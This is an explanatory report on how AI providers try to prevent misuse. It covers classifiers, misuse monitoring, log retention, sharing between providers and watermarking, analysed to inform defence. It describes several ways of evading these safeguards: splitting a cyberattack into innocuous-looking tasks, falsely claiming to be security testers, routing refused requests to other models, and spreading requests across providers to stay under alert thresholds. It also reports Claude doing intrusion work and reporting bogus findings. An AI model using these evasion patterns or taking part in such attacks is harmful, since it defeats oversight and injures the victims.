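CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, with nothing added, and tested the American models with their providers' classifiers switched on. This fairly compares what an attacker would encounter, but it does not show whose training is better or how Z.ai's own service would have responded. CAISI regards its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model when hosting it themselves, since they can also strip refusals out of the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model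 DeepSeek V4-Pro. When V4-Pro did refuse, the testers asked again a few times.

Fable 5's cyber filter was still useful despite GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.2 was less capable. On CAISI's exploit-development benchmark, with providers' filters off, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38% and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview earned 57%. A user whom Fable 5 refused in June would have gained nothing by switching to GLM-5.2, since even the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was stronger. This protection lasted only as long as the gap in ability. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described a successor with strong exploit-building skills and no meaningful safeguards.

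### Why Z.ai cannot filter for other hosts

Z.ai can put a classifier in front of its own service, but requests to other hosts never reach its machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists the weights as released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them as long as they keep the notice. Z.ai therefore gave up any contractual control over other hosts. A stricter licence could require hosts to filter, but Z.ai would still have to discover breaches and sue over them, often abroad.

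Third-party hosts could do the filtering themselves, and this has become technically easier. A host that runs open weights can read the model's internal activations, so it can use a probe as easily as Anthropic can. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Hosts can also download a classifier such as Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A developer could also publish a trained probe along with its weights, so that hosts wouldn't have to train their own.

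None of this helps with self-hosting, but for hosts, what is missing is mostly a reason to bother.

### The price of false alarms

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests (its recall) and blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). Both rates are close to the 2025 results, but the number of harmful requests is invented. On a typical day the classifier stops 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 40,000 legitimate ones, so about one in 4,200 blocked requests is harmful.

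The provider's managers see the 40,000 complaints but not the harm the classifier prevented, which would mostly have affected non-customers. If one false alarm in a thousand drives a customer away, the company loses 40 customers a day, or nearly 15,000 a year. A rival without a filter can take those customers and also avoid the cost of running a classifier.

Suppose 80% of the people the classifier stops get equally good help from an unfiltered model elsewhere. The classifier then prevents about two harmful outcomes a day instead of nine or ten, but still blocks as many legitimate requests. The table shows how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks for each harmful outcome it prevents. The last column uses the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured and assumes the same recall.

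| Harmful users who succeed elsewhere | 0.4% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 530 |
| 80% | 21,000 | 2,600 |

The spread of unfiltered models multiplies the number of legitimate requests blocked per prevented harm by five, while the better classifier divides it by eight. In this example, a company with a 2026 classifier and many unfiltered rivals therefore has a better case for filtering than a company with a 2025 classifier and none. That changes if nearly everyone seeking to cause harm can succeed elsewhere. At 99%, even the better classifier blocks about 53,000 legitimate requests for each harm it prevents.

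Whether blocking so many ordinary requests is justified depends on the harm it prevents. Blocking 21,000 of them to prevent one phishing email would be absurd, but it might be well worth it to prevent serious help with a pathogen. Giving a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal also reduces the inconvenience, since most users still get something they can use.

Some false alarms do much more harm than others, though. In July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, fight off an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Annoyance with filters also helps providers without them attract users. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought that Z.ai had released its model on a Saturday to exploit anger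 at Anthropic over "silent safeguards" that affected AI researchers. Switching doesn't have to cost more, either. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

### Reasons to keep the filter

If a company removes a working filter and a customer then uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can show that the company had a safeguard, knew what it was for and switched it off to please customers. It is uncertain how much weight courts would give this evidence, but a company with large assets has reason to worry. A small host with few assets, or one in a country where the victims cannot easily sue, has much less reason to worry.

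Business customers have reasons both to want output classifiers and to avoid them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes access controls and safety claims as questions that companies now raise when they buy AI. A bank does not want its customer-facing chatbot to write malware, but its security team will object if the filter blocks the team's own tests.

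Anthropic has so far answered such complaints by narrowing its filters. Opus 5 also hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 runs a probe on every request and a further check on whatever the probe flags, much like the design Cunningham and colleagues tested. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it adjusted the safety interventions again, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic is only one company, and it has an unusual stake in its reputation for safety, so its restraint is weak evidence about what a cheaper rival would do.

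Regulation gives the largest developers another reason to keep their filters. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, which probably excludes a firm that merely hosts GLM-5.2. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. Companies that already have filters therefore face the most pressure to keep them. Third-party hosts face the least, and they have little besides price to compete on because they sell the same weights as their competitors.

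## Misuse monitoring: the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in 2025

Providers use misuse monitoring to catch attackers whose individual requests look too ordinary for an output classifier to block. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

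### The campaign and the ten-day investigation

The hackers chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built their attack system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. The system split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which real security firms do routinely.

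Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems inside the organisation, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved the final list of what to take.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It said the attack's sustained nature triggered detection but did not name the signal. At the peak, the hackers' system sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. Over the ten days after detection, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

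The investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so monitoring caught the campaign only after it had done some harm. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, which means outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### The dispute over 80 to 90%

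Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, it added that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

Many security experts were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that critics thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the model's independence and played down the human role, and that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar split over how autonomous the operation was.

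The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. But people chose every target and approved every break-in, so their share of the important decisions was much larger. Some of Claude's work was also worthless, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The hackers had to check its results.

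A more serious problem is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic named no victims and published no prompts. It also omitted technical indicators, such as the attackers' IP addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. The company does not appear to have answered its critics directly, although the day after publication it corrected its summary, which had put the speed at thousands of requests per second. Its later threat reporting improves on this by including addresses and domains for many other cases.

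The dispute matters less for monitoring than for forecasts about AI hacking. If the hackers had done half the work themselves, Anthropic could still have connected the accounts and warned the victims. But a slower campaign with more human work might have been harder to notice because it would have looked more like ordinary customer use.

### What monitoring adds to blocking

Researchers have found that people can get harmful work done by splitting it into requests that each look innocuous. Investigators at the large providers see this regularly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges.

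A fraud case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows why. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. These personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation showed that the studio was charging users under false pretences. A stricter classifier would have had to block role-play in general to stop the scheme.

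To monitor for misuse, investigators first link sessions from accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or habits. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but his program always requested 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions per batch. Investigators can use such a habit to link accounts even when the names and addresses differ.

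Investigators who link enough sessions can often identify the group behind them. Iranian propaganda workers hid their location with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. Anthropic checked these details against public sources. A provider that knows the group can ban the whole organisation and watch for its return.

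The last step is to warn victims. An attacker usually has to tell the model whom to attack, so the provider may know about a break-in before the target does. If a classifier only blocks a request to scan a bank's network, the bank doesn't learn that it was targeted, and the attacker can try again elsewhere.

This monitoring requires looking through the work of many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of biology-related activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Monitoring is also often slow. One hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. Because the keys belonged to real customers, the hacktivist's traffic blended in with theirs.

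### Which steps survive a change of provider

Misuse monitoring by one company depends on that company seeing most of an operation. If attackers do some of their work elsewhere, how well the monitoring still works depends on where they do it.

| Step | Second closed provider | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking sessions | Works inside each company, fails between them unless they share information | Possible if the host keeps records and searches them | Fails |
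| Identifying the group | Harder, because each company holds only some of the clues | Possible, but the host may have no investigators | Fails, unless the group also uses a monitored service |
| Warning victims | Each company can warn the targets it sees | Possible only if the host has investigated | No provider can do it |

Suppose the hackers of 2025 had used Claude to scan networks and another company's model to write the break-in code. Anthropic would have seen what looked like a security test, and the other company would have seen some programming. Either company might still have become suspicious, but it would have had less evidence. If just one had banned the group, the hackers could have moved all their work to the other.

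Companies can fix some of this by sharing information. After OpenAI passed on a tip about the same kind of activity on its own service, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation producing fake grassroots tweets. OpenAI used one of Anthropic's published reports to link an influence operation described in it to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. How often this works depends partly on how long each company keeps its logs and whom it shares them with.

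A third-party host is well placed to monitor because every request passes through its machines, but it may not do so. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners report. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced the report (NIST AI 800-4) from three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers.

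Several of those difficulties are greater for hosts. Developers and hosts each have only part of the information. Monitoring costs money, and one participant pointed out that customers have no reason to pay for it unless they want it. Another said that many organisations do not check whether people use modified models for purposes such as generating child sexual abuse material. Even a host that finds misuse may be unable to share what it found, because logs can contain personal data and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing.

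Other limits in the NIST document apply to every provider, including the largest. Usage records can't definitively establish a user's intent. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume and speed of requests, and participants were unsure who should act when monitoring finds an anomaly. The document is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how large they are, because it reports what practitioners said and wrote without measuring how often monitoring fails, and it covers monitoring for all purposes, including ordinary faults.

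Providers cannot monitor how a model is used when users host it themselves. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover roughly 25 million SIM cards. The ban interrupted further design work but did not affect the platform already in use, which ran local models on the customer's own machines.

### Whether attackers have moved

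Attackers clearly use more than one model, but in the published cases they have been slower to abandon monitored providers. Most of the documented switching had causes other than fear of monitoring.

Attackers often need different tools for different jobs. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another developer to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. OpenAI found an influence operation, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for video models elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concludes more generally that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. This already weakens monitoring, since no company sees the whole operation, but attackers would do it even without monitoring.

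There is less evidence of people changing models to avoid safeguards, but two cases are quite clear. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After the bans, he tested a new version with sensitive biology prompts, and the test failed if a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm, but some of the work concerned making a virus more transmissible. In the other case, according to Anthropic, Z.ai staff tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

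In both cases people were avoiding refusals and filters. Neither shows an attacker leaving because a provider was searching for patterns across accounts, which is harder to notice before a ban.

Documented cases of self-hosting are even rarer. Besides the Malian platform, Anthropic described a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. He connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Neither case shows that the user chose a local model to escape detection. An intelligence service and a military researcher would have good reasons to keep their data off a foreign company's servers anyway.

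Some reports describe plans. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT how it might automate phishing further with DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or with which model. Anthropic's statement in 2025 that its espionage case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across leading models was an inference too, since the company could see only the use of Claude. Its expectation that more attackers would adopt the same methods has held up better. By September 2026 it had found similar autonomous attack systems among state spies, criminals and lone activists, some of them using software that anyone can download. (Attacks attributed to the open-weight GLM-5.3 are a separate matter, covered later.)

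Many of the attackers Anthropic banned tried hard to regain access. The operator of the biology platform succeeded within days. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks of further attacks. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days in the process, but failed. These efforts suggest that in 2026 at least some attackers still found the best closed models worth the risk of detection because they could not download anything as good.

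That reason to stay weakens as open-weight models improve, and for simpler work it may already be gone. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said that attackers were mostly using ChatGPT to improve existing tactics, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also found no evidence that the hackers it banned had gained new offensive abilities from its models. If they only wanted more polished phishing emails and faster debugging, a somewhat weaker model without monitoring would have worked nearly as well.

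### Why the reports can't settle it

An attacker who has moved entirely to a self-hosted model leaves no trace in any provider's records, so the cases providers publish overrepresent attackers who still use a provider's service. The two self-hosting cases were discovered because both users also had Claude accounts.

Providers' case counts can greatly understate the share of malicious groups that host their own models. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious groups, of which 800 use only monitored services and 200 host their own models. Of those 200, 20 also use a monitored service. If providers catch 10% of the 820 groups that use monitored services, they report 82 cases, only 2 of which involve self-hosting. A reader would conclude that about 2% of malicious groups self-host, when the true figure is 20%.

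Now suppose that a year later 500 groups host their own models, and providers have become better at detection, catching 20% and reporting 110 cases. Reports have risen by a third, even though more than a third of the groups that relied on monitored services have left. A fall in reports would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that monitoring deters attackers, that it misses them, or that they have gone elsewhere.

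Real reports are further from a random sample than this, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. This selection could exaggerate how often people use several models, if investigators find those cases more interesting. A larger Anthropic dataset avoids some of this problem by covering 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it still includes only people who used Claude and were caught.

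Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models in the 2026 cases, apart from one case of distillation, but this finding also calls for caution. Its classifiers may well have prevented misuse. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments, for instance, did all the work on Claude's weakest models because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked it. But attackers might also have avoided the most closely monitored models, or used them without Anthropic noticing.

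Security firms instead study phishing emails and malware found at victims. They can do this whichever model the attackers used, but they can rarely tell from this evidence whether the attackers used a model, or which one. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix described, but found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in that campaign.

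The two kinds of evidence sometimes overlap. Proofpoint and Volexity, two other security firms, had been tracking hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and OpenAI found accounts that matched some of their findings. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Hackers can run a downloaded model without registering an email address, so investigators would not have this kind of match.

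## Stored abuse logs: retention periods and sharing between providers

Investigators need stored logs to link an attacker's sessions and to search old traffic for earlier uses of a newly discovered trick. Logs can also reveal unusual activity on a hospital account whose credentials were stolen, or a user who has reworded one blocked request hundreds of times. Providers also need records to respond to courts and the police. The Frontier Model Forum calls logs a valuable and cost-effective support for other safeguards, but acknowledges that many users may not want a company to keep their conversations.

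### Thirty days, two years or nothing

Under its API policy of November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm. Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, according to its policy page *Covered Models*, which lists models up to 9 November 2026. If a classifier flags a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

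Many business customers want zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI grants this to approved customers, who are then responsible for ensuring their own users follow its rules. It still scans uploaded images and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a customer who was causing the risk.

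| Arrangement | Date of policy | Who stores the text | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | November 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | November 2026 | Nobody at OpenAI | Not stored, except suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, default | November 2026 | Anthropic | At least 30 days, and up to two years if flagged |
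| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Announced September 2026 | The customer | 30 days |

A thirty-day retention period is short for investigating some crimes. If a bank's customers take five weeks to report phishing emails, the provider may have already deleted the log unless a classifier flagged the conversation at the time. But investigators most need old logs for conversations that no classifier flagged.

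Zero retention also weakens monitoring during an attack. In 2025, Microsoft warned customers of its Azure OpenAI service that it may detect abuse less accurately if they opt out of human review.

Anthropic's 30-day rule applies wherever customers use the models, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic can insist on this because those companies need its permission to offer Claude. Companies that host GLM-5.2 don't need Z.ai's permission, so each decides for itself what to store. Storing less is cheaper and appeals to customers who care about privacy.

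### How customers changed Anthropic's rule

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, overriding some customers' existing zero-retention agreements. These customers could limit storage to projects that used the new models. Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions.

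In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its rule requiring data logs could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". About a week later, OpenAI, its main competitor, promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable models until the new system was ready. The strict rule had lasted about three months for these customers, even though Anthropic then had one of the strongest models on the market. A host that sells the same weights as ten other firms would find such a rule much harder to keep.

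According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs are stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still scans them for patterns and sends any warning to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also reports the type and severity of suspected misuse to OpenAI, so that OpenAI can act on it.

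Letting customers hold their own logs may work as well as storage at Anthropic for a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly for a customer like the studio behind the fake dating profiles, which would be reviewing warnings about itself. Both companies choose which customers qualify, which should exclude most customers like that. An attacker who uses accounts at several customers is a harder problem. Anthropic says it needs to compare activity across accounts, but it has not explained how its software would do so when each customer holds its own log and keys.

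### The 2025 preservation order

A log that a company keeps for safety can become evidence in a dispute unrelated to misuse. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI over copyright persuaded a court to order the company to preserve users' conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu customers.

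OpenAI had to keep new conversations until 26 September 2025. In October, the company was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

OpenAI called the demand an overreach based on speculation, but as the defendant it had reason to object. If ChatGPT had reproduced newspaper articles, the conversations would have been the most direct evidence. Only OpenAI had them, so a single order was enough to preserve them. It also stopped a great many people who had no part in the lawsuit from erasing private conversations. If those people had been spread over twenty providers, the plaintiffs would have needed many more orders, some of them in foreign courts.

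The longer storage did not help abuse investigators, because OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The order also gave business customers another reason to ask for zero retention, since a court cannot make a company preserve data it never stored. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

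### Twenty requests split between four providers

Suppose each provider alerts a reviewer when one customer makes six related suspicious requests within a month. An attacker who makes 20 such requests to one provider in that time triggers the alert with his sixth, and the reviewer can stop the other 14. If he spreads the 20 evenly over four providers, each sees five and no reviewer is alerted. A 21st request would trigger an alert at one of the four, but he can make five more without an alert for each provider he adds.

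The four providers could lower their thresholds without sharing anything. Suppose each has a million honest customers, who make one suspicious-looking request a month on average, at random. A threshold of six requests a month would flag about 600 of them, and a threshold of five would flag about 3,700. If the attacker takes the providers in turn, a threshold of five would catch him only at his 17th request. To catch him by his sixth, each provider would need a threshold of two, which would flag about 264,000 of its honest customers.

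If the four pooled their records and recognised him as one person, his sixth request would trigger the alert again. Honest people who use several services would also reach six more often, so the pool might need a somewhat higher threshold. But recognising him is difficult if he uses a different name and card each time. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes a list of what companies could compare to catch distillation: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". A hash is a short code computed from data. Identical data give identical codes, so companies can look for matches without showing each other the text. Changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so hashed prompts would expose a program that sends the same prompts everywhere, but not a person who rewords them.

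Privacy is a more serious objection. None of the four providers has a suspect to report, so to restore the alert they would have to share records of customers who are still below the threshold. In this example, about 632,000 of each provider's million honest customers make at least one suspicious-looking request a month and would end up in the pool. Sharing only hashed identifiers and counts, and deleting them after 30 days, would reduce the harm from a leak, but someone who obtained the pool could still hash every possible phone number and look for matches.

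### What the largest companies share

The main arrangement between AI developers is narrower than such a pool. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks) and threats (such as details of likely attackers), as well as evidence of dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving their monitoring.

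The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. This definition covers fraudulent accounts used for distillation better than it covers phishing by a paying customer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. These exchanges help each company improve its own filters, and a member can warn the others about an attacker it has identified. The Forum has not described any pooling of customers' logs, so the attacker with five requests at each of four members would probably still go unnoticed.

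Membership is also limited. The Forum does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-ups. It plans to try sharing with non-members but wants to start with other frontier developers, which would exclude third-party hosts at first. It reports that the agreement has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples that outsiders could check.

Technology companies have gone further with images of child sexual abuse. Specialist organisations keep lists of hashes of known images, and a service can check each upload against them. These hashes are usually designed to match even after an image has been resized or slightly edited. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, together with a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn. A small host can use the same kind of list as a large company without learning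 anything about another company's customers.

The method works because these images are illegal regardless of who sends them or why. A request to scan a network may come from an attacker or from the network's owner, and a list of forbidden requests couldn't be used to distinguish the two. Lists of known images also miss newly generated ones, so companies also need a classifier. Beyond these images, shared hashes would probably work best for other things that are suspicious in themselves, such as a known jailbreak that attackers copy word for word.

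### Competition law

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on and what information they may exchange. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on these limits in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in June. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But according to Just Security, Meserole also told Congress that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Their lawyers may be overcautious, and rivalry may be part of the reason members haven't discussed it.

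Companies that share lists of suspects could shut a legitimate customer out of every major service at once, or learn about each other's business. One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but wanted guidance from the competition authorities.

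Their question was about agreements to slow the release of new models, which would restrict competition far more than sharing threat data would. Much of the recent hostility concerns the same proposal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

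In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed a law explicitly protecting such sharing. That law does not cover the newer AI risks, and the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that they asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026.

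Guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect good-faith cooperation against listed dangers, including biological weapons, offensive cyber weapons and distillation by China. Smaller developers could also use this protection. A company would have to prove it had acted only to reduce those dangers. The Just Security article supports the bill, but its authors' institute advised the sponsors on it.

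The bill would also protect companies that coordinate delays in releasing models, as long as they notified the Justice Department first. This provision may make the bill harder to pass, because coordinated delay lacks the solid precedent that threat sharing has. Even if it passed, the bill would not cover ordinary fraud, which is not on its list of dangers.

Laws on sharing logs cannot help with self-hosted models, because no provider logs their use. If the attacker in the example sends five requests to a closed provider and the other fifteen to a model on his own machine, the pooled logs contain only those five even if providers share every log, and no reviewer is alerted.

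## Watermarks: SynthID, disclosure laws and open generators

A watermark is embedded in the text or picture, so a newspaper, school or social network with the right detector can find it without access to the provider's logs. But someone has to add the watermark, usually whoever runs the model.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the text watermark that researchers still compare new ones against. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random, favouring those with higher scores. Before each draw, the watermarking software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to colour a fixed share of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

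A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4. If a green and a red token were equally likely before the bonus, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. If the red token had a 99% chance because only one word fits, its chance falls only to about 93%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where several words would fit, and it seldom forces an odd word.

A detector that knows how the generator works can recreate the colours and count. It doesn't need the model. Its score is

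z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the green share of the vocabulary, and *g* is the number of tokens that turned out green. Text by someone who knows nothing of the colours should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number.

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. About one in two million unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000.

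Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in the example, but the text has only 50 tokens, z drops to about 2.4 and the detector misses the watermark. In a test with half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages. Most of the misses were passages where the next token was highly predictable, often because the model was reproducing memorised text.

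The formula is also an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that it flags more human text than the theory predicts. But the formula is still standard, and *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) uses it unchanged.

### SynthID, image marks and signed metadata

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus for green tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. The model draws eight candidate tokens from its own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A secret key and the last four tokens determine three random functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in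 pairs, and the one with the higher score on the first function wins, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token. A detector with the key averages these scores over the whole text, and the average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

A green bonus makes green words more common than they would be under the model's original probabilities. A tournament between pairs of tokens keeps each token's original probability on average, because a token favoured by one set of random functions is just as likely to lose under another. Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, found no loss of quality, and added the watermark to its Gemini service. It also released the software for anyone to use, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI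 text watermarking tool* (2024).

Image watermarking usually happens after the model has finished the picture. One neural network makes tiny changes across the pixels, and a second learns to recognise them even if someone has resized or compressed the file. Google's SynthID marks images in this general way, and has versions for audio and video.

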